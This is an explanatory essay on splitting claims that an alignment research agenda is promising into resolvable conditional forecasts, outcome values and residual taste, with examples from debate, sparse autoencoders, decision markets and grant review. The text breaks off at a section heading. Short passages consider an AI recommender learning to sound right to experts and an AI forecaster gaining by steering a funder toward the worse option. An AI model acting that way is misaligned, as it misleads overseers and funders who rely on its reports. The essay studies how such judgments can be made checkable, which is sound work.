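# Splitting judgments of research promise into testable forecasts and remaining value or taste

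## What it means to call a research agenda promising

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems whose work people can no longer check step by step. The field has more ideas than researchers, so someone has to choose among agendas, which are lines of research with a shared aim and method, larger than one experiment or paper. The choice usually rests on a promise judgment, which is an overall verdict that an agenda or project is worth pursuing, made before the results are in.

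Debate is one such agenda. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do, and the hope is that honest argument has the advantage, so that the judge picks better answers than he or she could alone. Suppose an experienced researcher says, "Debate is a promising alignment agenda." The researcher could mean several quite different things:

- The central hypothesis is probably true, and honest debaters do tend to win.
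- Experiments on debate will teach the field a lot, whichever way they come out.
- Work on debate has been solving problems quickly of late.
- Debate is a better use of the next million dollars than any rival agenda.
- Debate clears some minimum bar, whatever the rivals look like.
- Somebody in the field ought to work on it, though not necessarily the speaker or the listener.
- If debate works, a catastrophe caused by AI becomes less likely.

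A researcher can easily accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, they may think that debate will probably fail and also that nothing better is available.

### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

Philosophers of science have debated this problem in general terms for decades. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan distinguished two decisions that are both called "theory choice". Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means developing it, testing it and applying it to new cases. Laudan needed the distinction because a new theory almost always has less evidence behind it than the established one, and it could never gain that evidence if scientists worked only on the best-supported theory.

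Laudan's rule was to accept the theory that has solved the most significant problems so far and to pursue the one that is now solving new problems fastest. His example, which Fischer (2026) retells in *Scientific Promise*, is John Dalton's atomism. The dominant chemistry of Dalton's day explained reactions by the tendency of elements to bond more readily with some elements than with others. It had a century of support, and atomism had serious problems. But atomism predicted that substances combine in definite ratios, and that prediction gave chemists a task, working out relative atomic weights from the weights of elements in compounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, nearly everyone now agrees with some such distinction between accepting and pursuing a theory, though not necessarily with Laudan's measures of success.

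Laudan's rule for pursuit is hard to defend. Fischer points out that a brand-new theory has no rate of progress, so the rule cannot explain why the first person should work on it. The rule also assumes that past trends will continue, but whether they will is what someone deciding on pursuit wants to know. The verdict also depends on the period chosen. Particle physics looks stagnant if the count starts after the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, but highly successful if it includes the twentieth century. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, add that a field can progress slowly because few people work in it. General relativity stagnated from about 1925 to 1955 and then revived, and Laudan's rule would have given physicists no reason to work on it in between. All these objections apply to judging a young alignment agenda with a handful of researchers by this rule.

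Calling a research agenda promising says something about its future. As Fischer puts it, scientific promise is conditional, since nothing comes of it unless scientists put in the effort. "Debate is promising" therefore means something closer to "if people work on debate, then..." than to "debate will succeed".

### Reasons for pursuit that are not evidence of truth

Fleisher (2022) argues in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* that a promising theory need not be a likely one. In 1980 the medical consensus held that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robert Warren began to pursue the theory that bacteria caused many of them. The evidence favored the acid theory, which had produced reasonably successful treatments, and a landmark study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. A credence is the probability that a person or model gives to a statement, and for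 the sake of argument Fleisher puts the rational credence in the bacterial theory at about 0.15. Almost no researchers were working on the theory at the time.

Fleisher holds that the standards of good inquiry, not just the chance of fame, justified Marshall and Warren in pursuing their theory. One reason is that the theory was testable. Testability is poor evidence of truth, because most testable theories are false, but testing a theory advances inquiry even when the theory fails. A good analogy also advances inquiry, by suggesting new predictions and experiments that are useful even if the theory is wrong.

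The same fact can be a reason both to doubt a theory and to work on it. An anomaly, something a theory explains badly, is evidence against the theory, but it also gives researchers a definite problem to work on. Similarly, when nobody was working on the bacterial theory, the neglect was a reason to doubt it, since other experts had presumably judged it unlikely, and a reason to take it up, since one more researcher would make a large difference. Fleisher calls all such reasons to work on a theory inquisitive reasons, meaning that they favor an action because it is likely to promote successful inquiry.

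The ulcer case has the benefit of hindsight. The scientists who proposed the bacterial theory won a Nobel Prize, and neglected theories that stayed wrong are less popular examples. Fleisher also gives an example involving a failed theory. Edward Morley kept looking for the ether, the supposed medium of light waves, after his famous experiment with Albert Michelson had failed to find it. The ether did not exist, but the search still produced large improvements in experimental design.

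Whether a theory is true may be the wrong thing to check when evaluating a judgment that it is promising. Suppose the bacterial theory has a 0.15 probability of being true, and a two-year study has a 0.9 chance (an invented figure) of settling the question. Both numbers can be right, and the 0.9 is the stronger reason to do the study. Fleisher's reasons are evidence about what would happen if someone pursued the theory, which a person can forecast, and not evidence that the theory is true. They leave open what counts as success. Fleisher deliberately keeps "successful inquiry" neutral between truth, knowledge, understanding, problem solving and other aims.

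### Promising for whom, and for what

In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer propose that all claims that something is worth pursuing fit one pattern. It is rational for Y to pursue X if and only if pursuing X serves a set of goals Z, either sufficiently or better than the alternatives do. "Debate is promising" specifies only X, so the listener has to guess who should pursue debate, which goals it would serve, and whether it is being compared with alternatives.

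Debate is both a theory about when honest argument wins and a technology for training and supervising AI systems. A claim that it is promising should specify which is meant, because the criteria differ. A theory should explain things, while a technology should be useful, manageable and not too dangerous.

Y may be one scientist or a whole research community. When the claim concerns what a particular person or group should do, Šešelja and colleagues call it a research directive, and it depends on their skills, resources and circumstances. When it concerns what would be good for the field, they call it an evaluative stance. Confusing the two leads people to argue when they don't disagree. If one scientist concludes "I should pursue theory 1" and another "I should pursue theory 2", they have not contradicted each other, and both may agree that the field needs both theories.

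It also matters whether "promising" means "sufficiently promising" or "better than the alternatives", and whether one judges agendas singly or as a package. Šešelja and colleagues imagine four theories. Theories 1 and 3 tie for the top, theory 2 is slightly behind, and theory 4 is bad. Theory 3 would use the entire budget, but a funder could afford theories 1 and 2 together. The best package may then be 1 and 2, even though theory 3 is better than theory 2. One evaluator could therefore be right to call theory 2 "less promising", and another could be right to recommend funding it.

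The largest gap is Z, the goal. Some goals are epistemic, such as explanation or well-confirmed knowledge, and others are practical, such as preventing harm. Imagine two funders who agree on every prediction about debate. Both give a 60% chance that five years of work would produce a good theory of when honest argument wins, and a 5% chance that it would produce a method ready for use in the most capable AI systems. One funder wants understanding and calls debate promising. The other wants a usable safeguard within those five years and doesn't call it promising. They disagree only about the goal, so no experiment could settle their dispute.

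The goals must also be those of the person being advised. Šešelja and colleagues note that if Z is not among Y's goals, the claim that Y should pursue X has no force for Y. This matters little when one colleague advises another, since colleagues tend to share goals. It matters more when the advice comes from an AI system, whose recommendation might be well suited to goals that nobody at the laboratory holds.

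### Dividing the judgment into parts

If promise depends on what pursuit would bring about and on how much that would matter, it is natural to separate the two. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, write the worth of pursuing an idea as a sum:

worth of pursuit = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome) − expected cost

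Their possible outcomes are that researchers accept the idea, reject it, or remain undecided, and the probability of each is conditional on the decision to pursue the idea. They deliberately leave open the value of each outcome, because it depends on the researchers' goals and the state of their science. People with different goals can therefore agree on the probabilities even when they could never agree on the total.

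A split is the rewriting of a promise judgment along these lines. It has three parts.

A **conditional forecast** is a probability that a defined outcome will occur by a date if someone takes a stated action. For debate it might read: "If a funder spends $2 million on debate research in 2027, there is a 40% chance that by the end of 2029 a published experiment will show judges' accuracy to be at least ten percentage points higher with debate than without it." The wording must let people resolve the forecast, which means using a rule they set in advance to decide whether it came true.

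An **outcome value** is a rating of how much the outcome would matter if it occurred, on a scale shared with other outcomes. The speaker might give the debate result 30 points and a proven method for supervising the most capable systems 100.

The **remainder** is the part of the original judgment that the written forecasts and stated values do not reproduce. For example, the numbers might put debate level with a rival agenda, and the researcher might review them, find nothing to correct, and still say that debate is clearly more promising.

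Part of that remainder may be research taste, the judgment researchers use to choose problems, methods and experiments, which is often hard to put into words. The remainder can also include a forecast the speaker forgot to write down, a value the speaker would rather not admit to, or inconsistency. Some of it may deserve no weight. Fleisher imagines a scientist, Sammy, who works better on a diet of sandwiches and so prefers the laboratory nearer the sandwich shop. Fleisher denies that the sandwiches are a proper reason to favor that laboratory's theory, even though they might raise Sammy's output.

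How much of a judgment of promise can be split into forecasts and remaining value or taste is an open question, and philosophers give little reason to expect a clean split. Duerr and Fischer accept that expected gain depends on how valuable the outcomes are and how likely the project is to achieve them, but say that weighing the two typically can't be reduced to a numerical calculation. They ask instead that a person's trade-offs in one case be consistent with that person's judgments in others. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues do give a formula, but say that in practice such decisions are a matter of informed judgment.

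According to Fischer, Jamie Shaw goes further and argues that all proposals for research with no practical deadline are equally viable, so choosing between them is "a matter of taste". Shaw cites studies in which reviewers' scores predict later success to some degree over less than five years, but not over longer periods. Shaw exempts urgent research, where practical or moral needs set the timetable. Much of alignment research seems to qualify, since its results are useful only if they arrive before the systems they are meant for. But if Shaw is right about the five-year limit, forecasts about an agenda's next few years deserve more trust than forecasts about its eventual payoff, which is often what people mean by its promise.

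### What an overseer could check

Splitting promise judgments would be worth some effort even if only people made them, but it matters more once AI systems make them too. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues describe systems built to propose or flag fruitful research ideas. In one test, researchers rated 4,451 ideas from such a system and found nearly a quarter interesting or very interesting. But an expert's interest is itself a kind of promise judgment, so the test compares one unchecked judgment with another. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues also warn of "illusions of pursuitworthiness", in which the speed and ease of deep learning lead scientists to overestimate how much ideas are worth pursuing.

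An AI system might take the experienced researcher's place and recommend debate to the people responsible for checking its work. These overseers have no collection of past agendas with agreed labels of "promising" and "not promising" against which to score the recommendation. They could reward the system for recommendations that experts like, but it may then learn to sound right, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect human judgment to go systematically wrong on tasks that include choosing research directions. Waiting for results helps only partly, because nobody learns what a rejected agenda would have achieved, and people who agree on everything a funded agenda produced can still dispute whether it was worth the money.

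Forecasts are easier to score. One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance, about seven happen. Calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster who always says 50% passes whenever half the events occur. A stricter test is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 0.7 to an event that happened and 0.2 to one that did not scores (0.3² + 0.2²) / 2 = 0.065. Saying 0.5 both times would have scored 0.25.

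These scores are available only after the forecasts resolve, which may be years after the money is spent, so overseers might also look inside the model. While a neural network processes a text, it computes many internal values, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on labeled examples to detect some property from these activations, such as whether the model treats a statement as true. In a toy network with two activations, 2.0 and −1.0, a probe with learned weights of 0.5 and 0.3 would compute 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.3 × (−1.0) = 0.7. Because 0.7 is above the probe's cutoff of zero, it would output "true". The weights define a truth direction, which is a direction in the space of possible activations along which true and false statements separate.

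Applying such a probe to "debate is a promising alignment agenda" would yield a number that is hard to interpret. The probe might be detecting a representation in the model that experts commonly call debate promising, that debate would serve some goal, or that the central hypothesis is likely. The forecast about judges and ten percentage points is far more definite. Overseers can compare the probe's reading of it with the 40% that the model wrote down, and in 2030 they can compare both with what happened.

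## Rewriting the claim as conditional forecasts

The forecast about debate and a gain of ten percentage points is only a sentence long, but whoever writes such a forecast has to make six decisions. It is easiest to make them in this order:

1. Name the action and its budget. "If people work on debate" could mean two graduate students or a third of the field. "If a funder spends $2 million on debate research in 2027" describes something a person can do or decline to do.
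2. Name the outcome. It should be part of what the speaker meant by "promising", such as judges reaching more correct answers.
3. Choose a measure and a threshold. This includes choosing a comparison. Debate might raise accuracy by fifteen points over judges who work alone, but by only five over judges who hear a single AI adviser.
4. Set a date, late enough for the research to finish and early enough to inform the next decision.
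5. Say who resolves the forecast, and from what evidence.
6. Estimate the chance of the same outcome without the action. If it is 40% with the grant and 35% without, the grant adds only five points.

In the summer of 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasting software, did much the same for 18 AI safety proposals. Each forecast in its *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* gives the chance that, by the end of 2028, a named outside party will take a costly, publicly documented action that relies on the project's new work. For Transluce, which builds tools for evaluating AI systems, the outcome is that two leading AI developers or government safety institutes document using its tools in official evaluations. FutureSearch puts the chance at 21% if the donor gives nothing, 25% for $500,000 and 31% for the full $1.96 million.

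If a donor gives nothing, other funders may still support the project. The alignment research group Timaeus has a 46% chance of reaching its outcome without the donor and 49% with $589,000. The difference is small because Timaeus has merged into a larger, well-funded nonprofit. The campaign group ControlAI has a 39% chance without the donor and 70% with $1 million. A donor who looked only at the chance of success without a gift would prefer Timaeus, even though the money would make little difference there.

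The resolution rule can also affect a forecast more than the research does. In its rationale for the Transluce forecast, FutureSearch notes that many organizations already use the tools privately but rarely name their toolmakers in official documents. The 21% therefore depends largely on how often organizations cite their toolmakers. FutureSearch chose to forecast uptake because impact is hard to measure, and it says the two are not the same.

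None of these forecasts resolves before the end of 2028, so they are better evidence of how to write such forecasts than of how accurate they are. Forecasters can also disagree widely about a precisely worded question. When FutureSearch gave three of the questions to an ordinary AI agent, the agent put ControlAI's chance without the donor at 55%, compared with FutureSearch's 39%, because it had accepted the group's own count of its supporters. For another proposal, the agent's estimate was 28%, compared with FutureSearch's 11%, because it had found favorable evidence that FutureSearch had missed.

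Conditional forecasts can also mislead because the condition itself can be evidence about the world. A staff member of the Forecasting Research Institute describes this problem in *Forecasting*. Participants in the Institute's projects gave probabilities conditional on some policy passing, and they sensibly considered what kind of world would pass it, so their answers mixed the policy's effects with clues about the world. Similarly, a forecaster who learns that a funder spent $2 million on debate may infer that early experiments went well. Success would then be more likely in worlds with the grant, even if the money achieved nothing.

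Forecasts are more useful when the condition includes the reason for the action. If a lottery decides who gets the $2 million, the grant is not evidence about debate, and the difference between the two probabilities is the effect of the money. Telling forecasters to hold everything else equal also helps, but nobody can score a forecast about a world in which only one thing changes.

### Intermediate outcomes, negative results and surprises

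An agenda's payoff may be decades away, so most of the forecasts have to be about steps toward it. Suppose debate has a 40% chance of passing its first large experiment, a 30% chance of keeping its advantage with much more capable debaters if it passes, and a 20% chance of being adopted by a leading developer if the advantage persists. If adoption requires both earlier steps, its probability is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 2.4%.

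The Forecasting Research Institute has developed conditional trees for questions of this kind. A conditional tree is a branching set of questions that shows how each answer would change the forecast of the final outcome. In the debate example, success in the first experiment would raise the chance of adoption from 2.4% to 6%, and failure would reduce it to zero. The experiment is therefore a useful question to include, while a step that would move the final forecast only from 2.4% to 2.5% is hardly worth including.

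The probability of a final outcome is found by multiplying the conditional probabilities of the steps leading to it. In *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025), the AI safety startup Geodesic invited the public to bet on nine proposed student projects and promised to run those with the best predicted results. The bets covered five outcomes, including a paper within nine months and, if there was a paper, acceptance at a top conference and at least ten citations within a year. Geodesic ranked projects by the simple average of the probabilities. A reader pointed out that this can favor a project that is less likely to succeed. Suppose project A has an 80% chance of a paper and, given a paper, a 50% chance each of acceptance and of ten citations. Project B has only a 20% chance of a paper, but any paper would certainly achieve both. B has the higher average across these three probabilities, 73%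 to 60%, although A is twice as likely to end with an accepted paper (40% against 20%). Geodesic kept the average because it was easy to read and such cases seemed unlikely.

The 60% chance that debate misses its ten-point target covers both a large, careful study that finds no benefit, which could save other researchers years of work, and a small, muddled study with inconclusive results. The forecaster should therefore divide the 60% into, say, 35% for a clear negative and 25% for an unclear result, and define "clear" in advance, perhaps by a minimum number of judges and questions.

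Surprises are harder to forecast because nobody can write a resolution rule for an outcome they haven't imagined. One option is to forecast the chance that the work produces an unlisted outcome that an agreed panel rates at least as valuable as the least valuable listed one. Past grants can help estimate that chance. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes a $143,000 grant that got Timaeus started in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with the alignment nonprofit Resolution, which received a $160 million grant. A list of likely outcomes drawn up in 2023 would hardly have included this result. But Manifund was raising money and chose the case as a success, so a forecaster would also need to know how many similar grants achieved little.

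### Sparse autoencoders as an example

By 2024, many researchers regarded sparse autoencoders as a promising agenda in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, mainly aimed to scale them to larger models and study their basic science.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns to rewrite another model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. The dictionary may hold from 16,000 to a million features, but only a handful are active for any given word. Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

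loss = squared error in rebuilding the activations + λ × penalty for using many features

The constant λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. Researchers hoped the features would match concepts people can understand. One feature, for example, responds to mentions of living rooms. If the dictionary captured a model's concepts completely and cleanly, people could inspect and edit the concepts the model was using.

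Suppose that at the end of 2024 a funder was deciding whether to spend $1 million on SAE research the following year. An advocate could have turned "promising" into five forecasts, each beginning "If the funder makes the grant":

1. In a test that a leading AI company publishes by the end of 2025, probes built on SAE features will detect harmful requests at least as well as ordinary probes on the raw activations, using kinds of prompts absent from training.
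2. In the largest comparison published by the end of 2025, adding SAE probes to a standard set of methods will improve average results on difficult classification tasks.
3. By the end of 2025, a research team will report that SAE features revealed a flaw in its data that it had overlooked.
4. In a benchmark published by the end of 2026 that includes both, SAEs will do at least as well as direct edits to the activations at steering a model, which means changing its behavior from the inside.
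5. By the end of 2026, SAEs will recover at least half of the true features in a published test on artificial data.

The list gives no probabilities because anyone filling them in now already knows the results. Hindsight also affects the choice of questions, since these are ones that researchers happened to answer. Forecasts written in hindsight only illustrate the method and don't show how well anyone would have forecast in 2024. The grant is invented, but researchers did comparable work, so their results bear on all five questions.

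The forecast about harmful requests fails. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, including new tricks for getting around a model's safety training. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An ordinary linear probe reached 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes using a single SAE feature did worse. Using five or more features closed most of the gap, but these probes still lost more accuracy on unfamiliar prompts than the ordinary probe did, when the team had predicted they would lose less.

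The forecast about difficult tasks fails too, and on broader evidence. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 classification datasets. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. This mimics the situation of a practitioner, who has to choose a method before seeing its final score. Under ordinary conditions, they picked SAE probes for 14 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them didn't improve the average when training data were scarce or unbalanced either. In direct comparisons, SAE probes generally did worse than ordinary probes when labels were wrong or the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

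The forecast about flawed data succeeds. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks was separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only their harmless examples contained questions. But Kantamneni and colleagues showed that simple methods could also find such flaws, so the forecast would probably have failed if it had required a discovery that simpler methods couldn't make. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that early results repeatedly favored SAEs, but the advantage vanished once Kantamneni and colleagues had worked hard on the alternative. A forecast should therefore specify how strong the competing method has to be.

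*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports a steering benchmark in which researchers tried to control the language of a model's answers. Direct edits scored 84.5 and SAE edits 42.3. The steering forecast fails, but the reason is uncertain because the two methods acted on different layers of the model.

The forecast about artificial data is badly written because it doesn't specify the test, or even who would choose it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built data with known features and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another test on artificial data, in which one type of SAE recovered 98.4% when it could use 20 features at a time and 23.4% when it could use 50. Advocates and critics could each cite a published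 test and claim to have won.

These results didn't settle whether SAEs had been promising. Smith and colleagues put less effort into basic SAE research, but they say their probing results alone would not have changed their course. They also considered other groups' failures, known defects in the features, and the small number of convincing successes. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the probing experiments tested the wrong thing. Even an SAE that captured every concept perfectly might not produce better probes, so failing to produce them is weak evidence that an SAE misses concepts. Smith and colleagues concede that they are now less sure an ideal SAE should outperform ordinary probes. They still consider the size of the gap evidence against SAEs, because it suggests that the features miss something an ordinary probe can find.

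Marks's objection applies to any split. An advocate may accept how every forecast resolved and still keep the original judgment, because the forecasts were never closely tied to it. The advocate can guard against this by stating beforehand how much each result would change the judgment. The link needs particular care when the forecasts concern intermediate outcomes. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* notes that newer SAE designs reconstructed activations more accurately but warns that this may be a poor guide to usefulness. A 2024 forecast of better reconstruction would have come true but given the funder little evidence of the research's promise.

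The SAE work also found that ordinary linear probes, included only as a comparison, take little compute and detect harmful requests very well. An advocate would probably have left this result off the list. Smith and colleagues expect developers to find many uses for the probes in monitoring AI systems.

### When nobody takes the action

A conditional forecast resolves only if its condition comes true. Geodesic ran three of its nine projects and canceled the bets on the other six, so nobody will learn whether those six forecasts were any good. Forecasters also have a reason to lie when some of their forecasts will never be checked.

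*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert believes that the wind figure is right but that solar's true chance is only 1/3. The company rewards experts for improving its forecasts, but it can check only the forecast for the option it chooses. If the expert is honest, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert corrects the solar figure but falsely says that wind has no chance, the company picks solar and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 of a point. The expert therefore gains by steering the company to the worse investment, and an AI system rewarded for accurate forecasts about funded agendas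 would face the same incentive.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, worked out a remedy. A prediction market lets people bet on an event, so that the price serves as a forecast, and a decision market runs one such market for each option. The decision maker gives every option some chance of selection, draws one at random using those chances, and multiplies the forecaster's score by one divided by the chance of the option drawn. An agenda with a 2% chance of funding gets a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, and one with an 80% chance gets 1.25. A forecaster's expected total is then:

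sum over options of (chance of selection × 1/chance of selection × expected score) = sum of expected scores

Forecasts about the unlikely agenda count only one time in fifty, but they then count fifty times as much, so the two effects cancel on average. The forecaster therefore gains nothing by influencing the choice and does best by being honest about every option. Chen and colleagues also proved that the randomness is unavoidable, because no scoring rule can make honesty the uniquely best policy if any option has no chance of being selected.

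With ten agendas and a 2% minimum chance for each, a funder would back something other than the favorite up to 18% of the time. Payments also become erratic, since an improvement normally worth $100 pays $5,000 when an option with a 2% chance is chosen. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) also criticizes the erratic rewards and large worst-case losses. Lowering the minimum chance reduces the number of bad choices but raises the largest possible payment, without limit as the chance approaches zero. Chen and colleagues themselves doubt that managers would keep a promise to occasionally hire the worse candidate.

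Geodesic did not randomize. JasonB, one of the organizers, argued that the risk of distortion was low because the project mentors, who wanted good projects, were also trading in the markets. That may be adequate for student projects, but it relies on well-informed traders with the right motives, which an overseer evaluating an AI system's forecasts can't assume. The 2014 paper suggests another option: ask a single expert for a recommendation and pay according to how well the chosen option turns out. The decision maker then needs no lottery but receives only a recommendation, the kind of unsplit judgment that the forecasts were supposed to replace.

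A funder could probably use the lottery most practically by choosing the clear winners in the ordinary way and drawing lots only among proposals near the cutoff, where a wrong choice does little harm. Forecasters would then have an incentive to forecast honestly on the proposals in the draw, provided that they couldn't influence which ones entered it. Even so, the scores would accumulate slowly. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes markets on several proposed self-experiments, of which the experimenter ran only two, too few to learn much from.

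### Forecasts that change what researchers do

Forecasts about researchers' choices, such as how many papers on debate will appear in 2028, can affect the outcome they predict. If a respected forecaster predicts that research on debate will soon grow quickly, some students may choose the topic for that reason, which makes the growth more likely. Others may avoid it because they expect competition, which makes the growth less likely.

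*Automating Pursuitworthiness* (Khosrowi, 2026) examines this problem for AI systems that predict discoveries and recommend research topics. Developers usually test these systems on past research, which the predictions could not have influenced, so a high score suggests that the system has captured something real about how science develops. Once scientists start reading the predictions, a high score may mean only that they follow the system's suggestions. The system might be speeding up good work that would have happened anyway, prompting good projects that nobody would otherwise have tried, or drawing people away from better projects into worthless ones. Its accuracy would look the same in each case.

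Khosrowi concludes that evaluating such systems will require, at a minimum, experiments, because nobody can otherwise observe what scientists would have done without the predictions. For example, an organization could record forecasts for 40 research topics, publish a random 20 and seal the rest. If the topics with published forecasts attracted more work than those with similar sealed forecasts, the difference would be an estimate of the forecasts' influence.

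Careful wording removes part of the problem. The forecast "If ten researchers work on debate for a year, judges' accuracy will rise by ten points" fixes the amount of effort, so it can't come true merely by attracting more people. A favorable forecast may still affect outcomes such as citations and adoption by changing what other people think of the work.

### Questions that only opinion can settle

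Some outcomes have no obvious measure. In 2022 the forecaster tailcalled set up a group of markets on whether particular alignment agendas would seem important four years later, to be settled by tailcalled's own opinion. One of them, *Will tailcalled think that the Natural Abstractions alignment research program has achieved...*, concerned John Wentworth's program, which is based on the idea that any capable learner will arrive at the same simple concepts for describing the world. tailcalled promised to decide by October 20, 2026 whether the program had produced any important results, probably after asking researchers such as Wentworth and Steven Byrnes for advice. At one point traders put the chance that it would at 27%.

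The date has passed, but it is unclear whether or how tailcalled resolved the question. Anyone who bets on it is predicting one person's later judgment, which depends on that person's changing standards and choice of advisers as well as on the research. The likely advisers included Wentworth, whose own program was being judged. One trader asked what would happen if the work led researchers to a different approach. tailcalled replied that pointing to a good new direction would count as an important achievement, but a change of direction unrelated to the program might not. The answer is reasonable, but it came after betting had begun.

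A panel with written criteria depends less on one person. In Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?*, the two sides agreed on three judges in advance. The judges will review the top 20 AI research papers from December 2026 and decide for each one whether an AI agent did most of the research after receiving a single high-level goal. They still have to use judgment, but on a specified question about specified papers.

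A funder could do the same for Natural Abstractions by naming judges in 2022 who don't work on the program, and asking them in 2026 whether any of its results had changed how another research group builds interpretability tools. The judges should vote separately before they confer, so the funder can see how much they disagree. If they split two to one, the forecast still resolves, but the funder learns that the outcome was partly a matter of taste.

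## Putting values on the outcomes and adding them up

Even with perfect forecasts, a funder would have to decide how much to value each outcome. If debate is more likely to produce a useful experiment and a rival agenda is more likely to produce a working safeguard, the choice depends on how much more the safeguard matters. Once every outcome has a value, the funder can multiply each value by the outcome's probability under a given agenda and add up the results. Economists call this sum expected utility.

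### Expected utility in grant review

Economists brought the method to grant review in response to a complaint that reviewers reject risky projects. In the early 2020s, reviewers in the largest grant program of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored each proposal on five criteria, including significance and approach, and then gave it an overall score. No formula linked the overall score to the five criterion scores, so a reviewer who expected a project to fail could mark it down without considering how much success would be worth. *Peer review* (2022) reports an experiment with mock reviewers' comments in which a proposal's risks predicted its scores more strongly than its strengths did.

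Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, proposed a form on which the reviewer lists the project's main outcome and any likely secondary outcome, and gives each a value from 0 to 100 and a probability. The agency then calculates the total, so the reviewer doesn't give an overall score. The agency can also calculate how widely the possible results spread around that total, so a program meant for safe projects can favor a smaller spread.

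They illustrate why secondary outcomes matter with IceCube, an array of light sensors frozen into the ice at the South Pole to detect neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. Early on, the team discovered that it had placed its instrument too high, in ice full of bubbles. It then realized that the misplaced instrument was an extremely sensitive detector of supernovae, or exploding stars. The drilling also taught glaciologists about deep ice. A reviewer who considered only the main goal would have missed both results.

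Franzoni and Stephan also divide the probability of an outcome into two factors:

P(outcome) = P(it is possible in nature) × P(this proposal achieves it, if it is possible)

For IceCube, the natural factor depended on how often detectable neutrinos from distant objects reach the Pole, which the team could model from earlier experiments. The factor for the proposal was much harder to judge. The team expected to find clear ice at a depth of about 500 meters, but it was about 1,000 meters deeper.

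Splitting a probability into parts can show that people have different reasons for the same forecast. Suppose Ana and Ben both give a 40% chance that a debate experiment will show a ten-point gain. Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that debate has such an advantage and an 80% chance that the experiment would detect it, while Ben puts these chances at 80% and 50%. If the experiment finds no gain, Ana's estimate of the chance that the advantage exists should fall from 50% to about 17%, but Ben's should fall only from 80% to about 67%. Ben could then reasonably ask for a better experiment and Ana want to stop.

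### Adding up outcomes that can happen together

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organization, turned the proposal into a detailed procedure in 2023. Wu and Dworkin, in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, begin with outcomes of which only one can occur, such as a clear success, a clear failure and a muddled result. If uᵢ is the value of outcome i and P(mᵢ) is its probability, then:

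expected utility = sum of uᵢ P(mᵢ)

Many projects have outcomes that can occur together. If two outcomes are worth as much together as they are separately, the funder can add up the three ways of achieving something:

u₁ P(only m₁) + u₂ P(only m₂) + (u₁ + u₂) P(both)

The chance of getting only the first outcome is P(m₁) − P(both), and the chance of getting only the second is P(m₂) − P(both). After substitution, all the terms containing P(both) cancel:

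expected utility = u₁ P(m₁) + u₂ P(m₂)

The plain sum is therefore correct whether or not the outcomes are independent. Wu and Dworkin set up the calculation properly, but their last line wrongly subtracts (u₁ + u₂) P(both). Franzoni and Stephan make the opposite mistake by adding a similar term. For example, a project that is certain to achieve two outcomes, worth 10 and 30, is worth 40, but Wu and Dworkin's formula gives 0 and Franzoni and Stephan's gives 80.

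The total needs correcting only when the values overlap. If two methods do nearly the same job, having both may be worth 35 instead of 40, and the funder should subtract 5 × P(both). The forecasters then also have to estimate the chance of getting both.

Research milestones usually build on one another, and the value of a later milestone includes the value of the earlier ones. For these cases Wu and Dworkin count only what each milestone adds:

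expected utility = sum of (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁) P(mᵢ), with u₀ = 0

Suppose a ten-point gain from debate is worth 30 points and has a 40% chance, and a proven method for supervising the most capable systems is worth 100 points, including those 30, and has a 12% chance. The expected value is 30 × 0.40 + 70 × 0.12 = 20.4. Multiplying 0.12 by the full 100 would count the first 30 points twice and give 24.

These totals describe the project, not the grant. If the chance of the ten-point gain is 40% with the grant and 35% without it, as before, the experiment's expected value is 12 points, but the grant adds only 1.5. Money can't change whether honest debate has an advantage, so those 1.5 points come entirely from a higher chance that somebody demonstrates it.

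### A scale on which each point doubles the value

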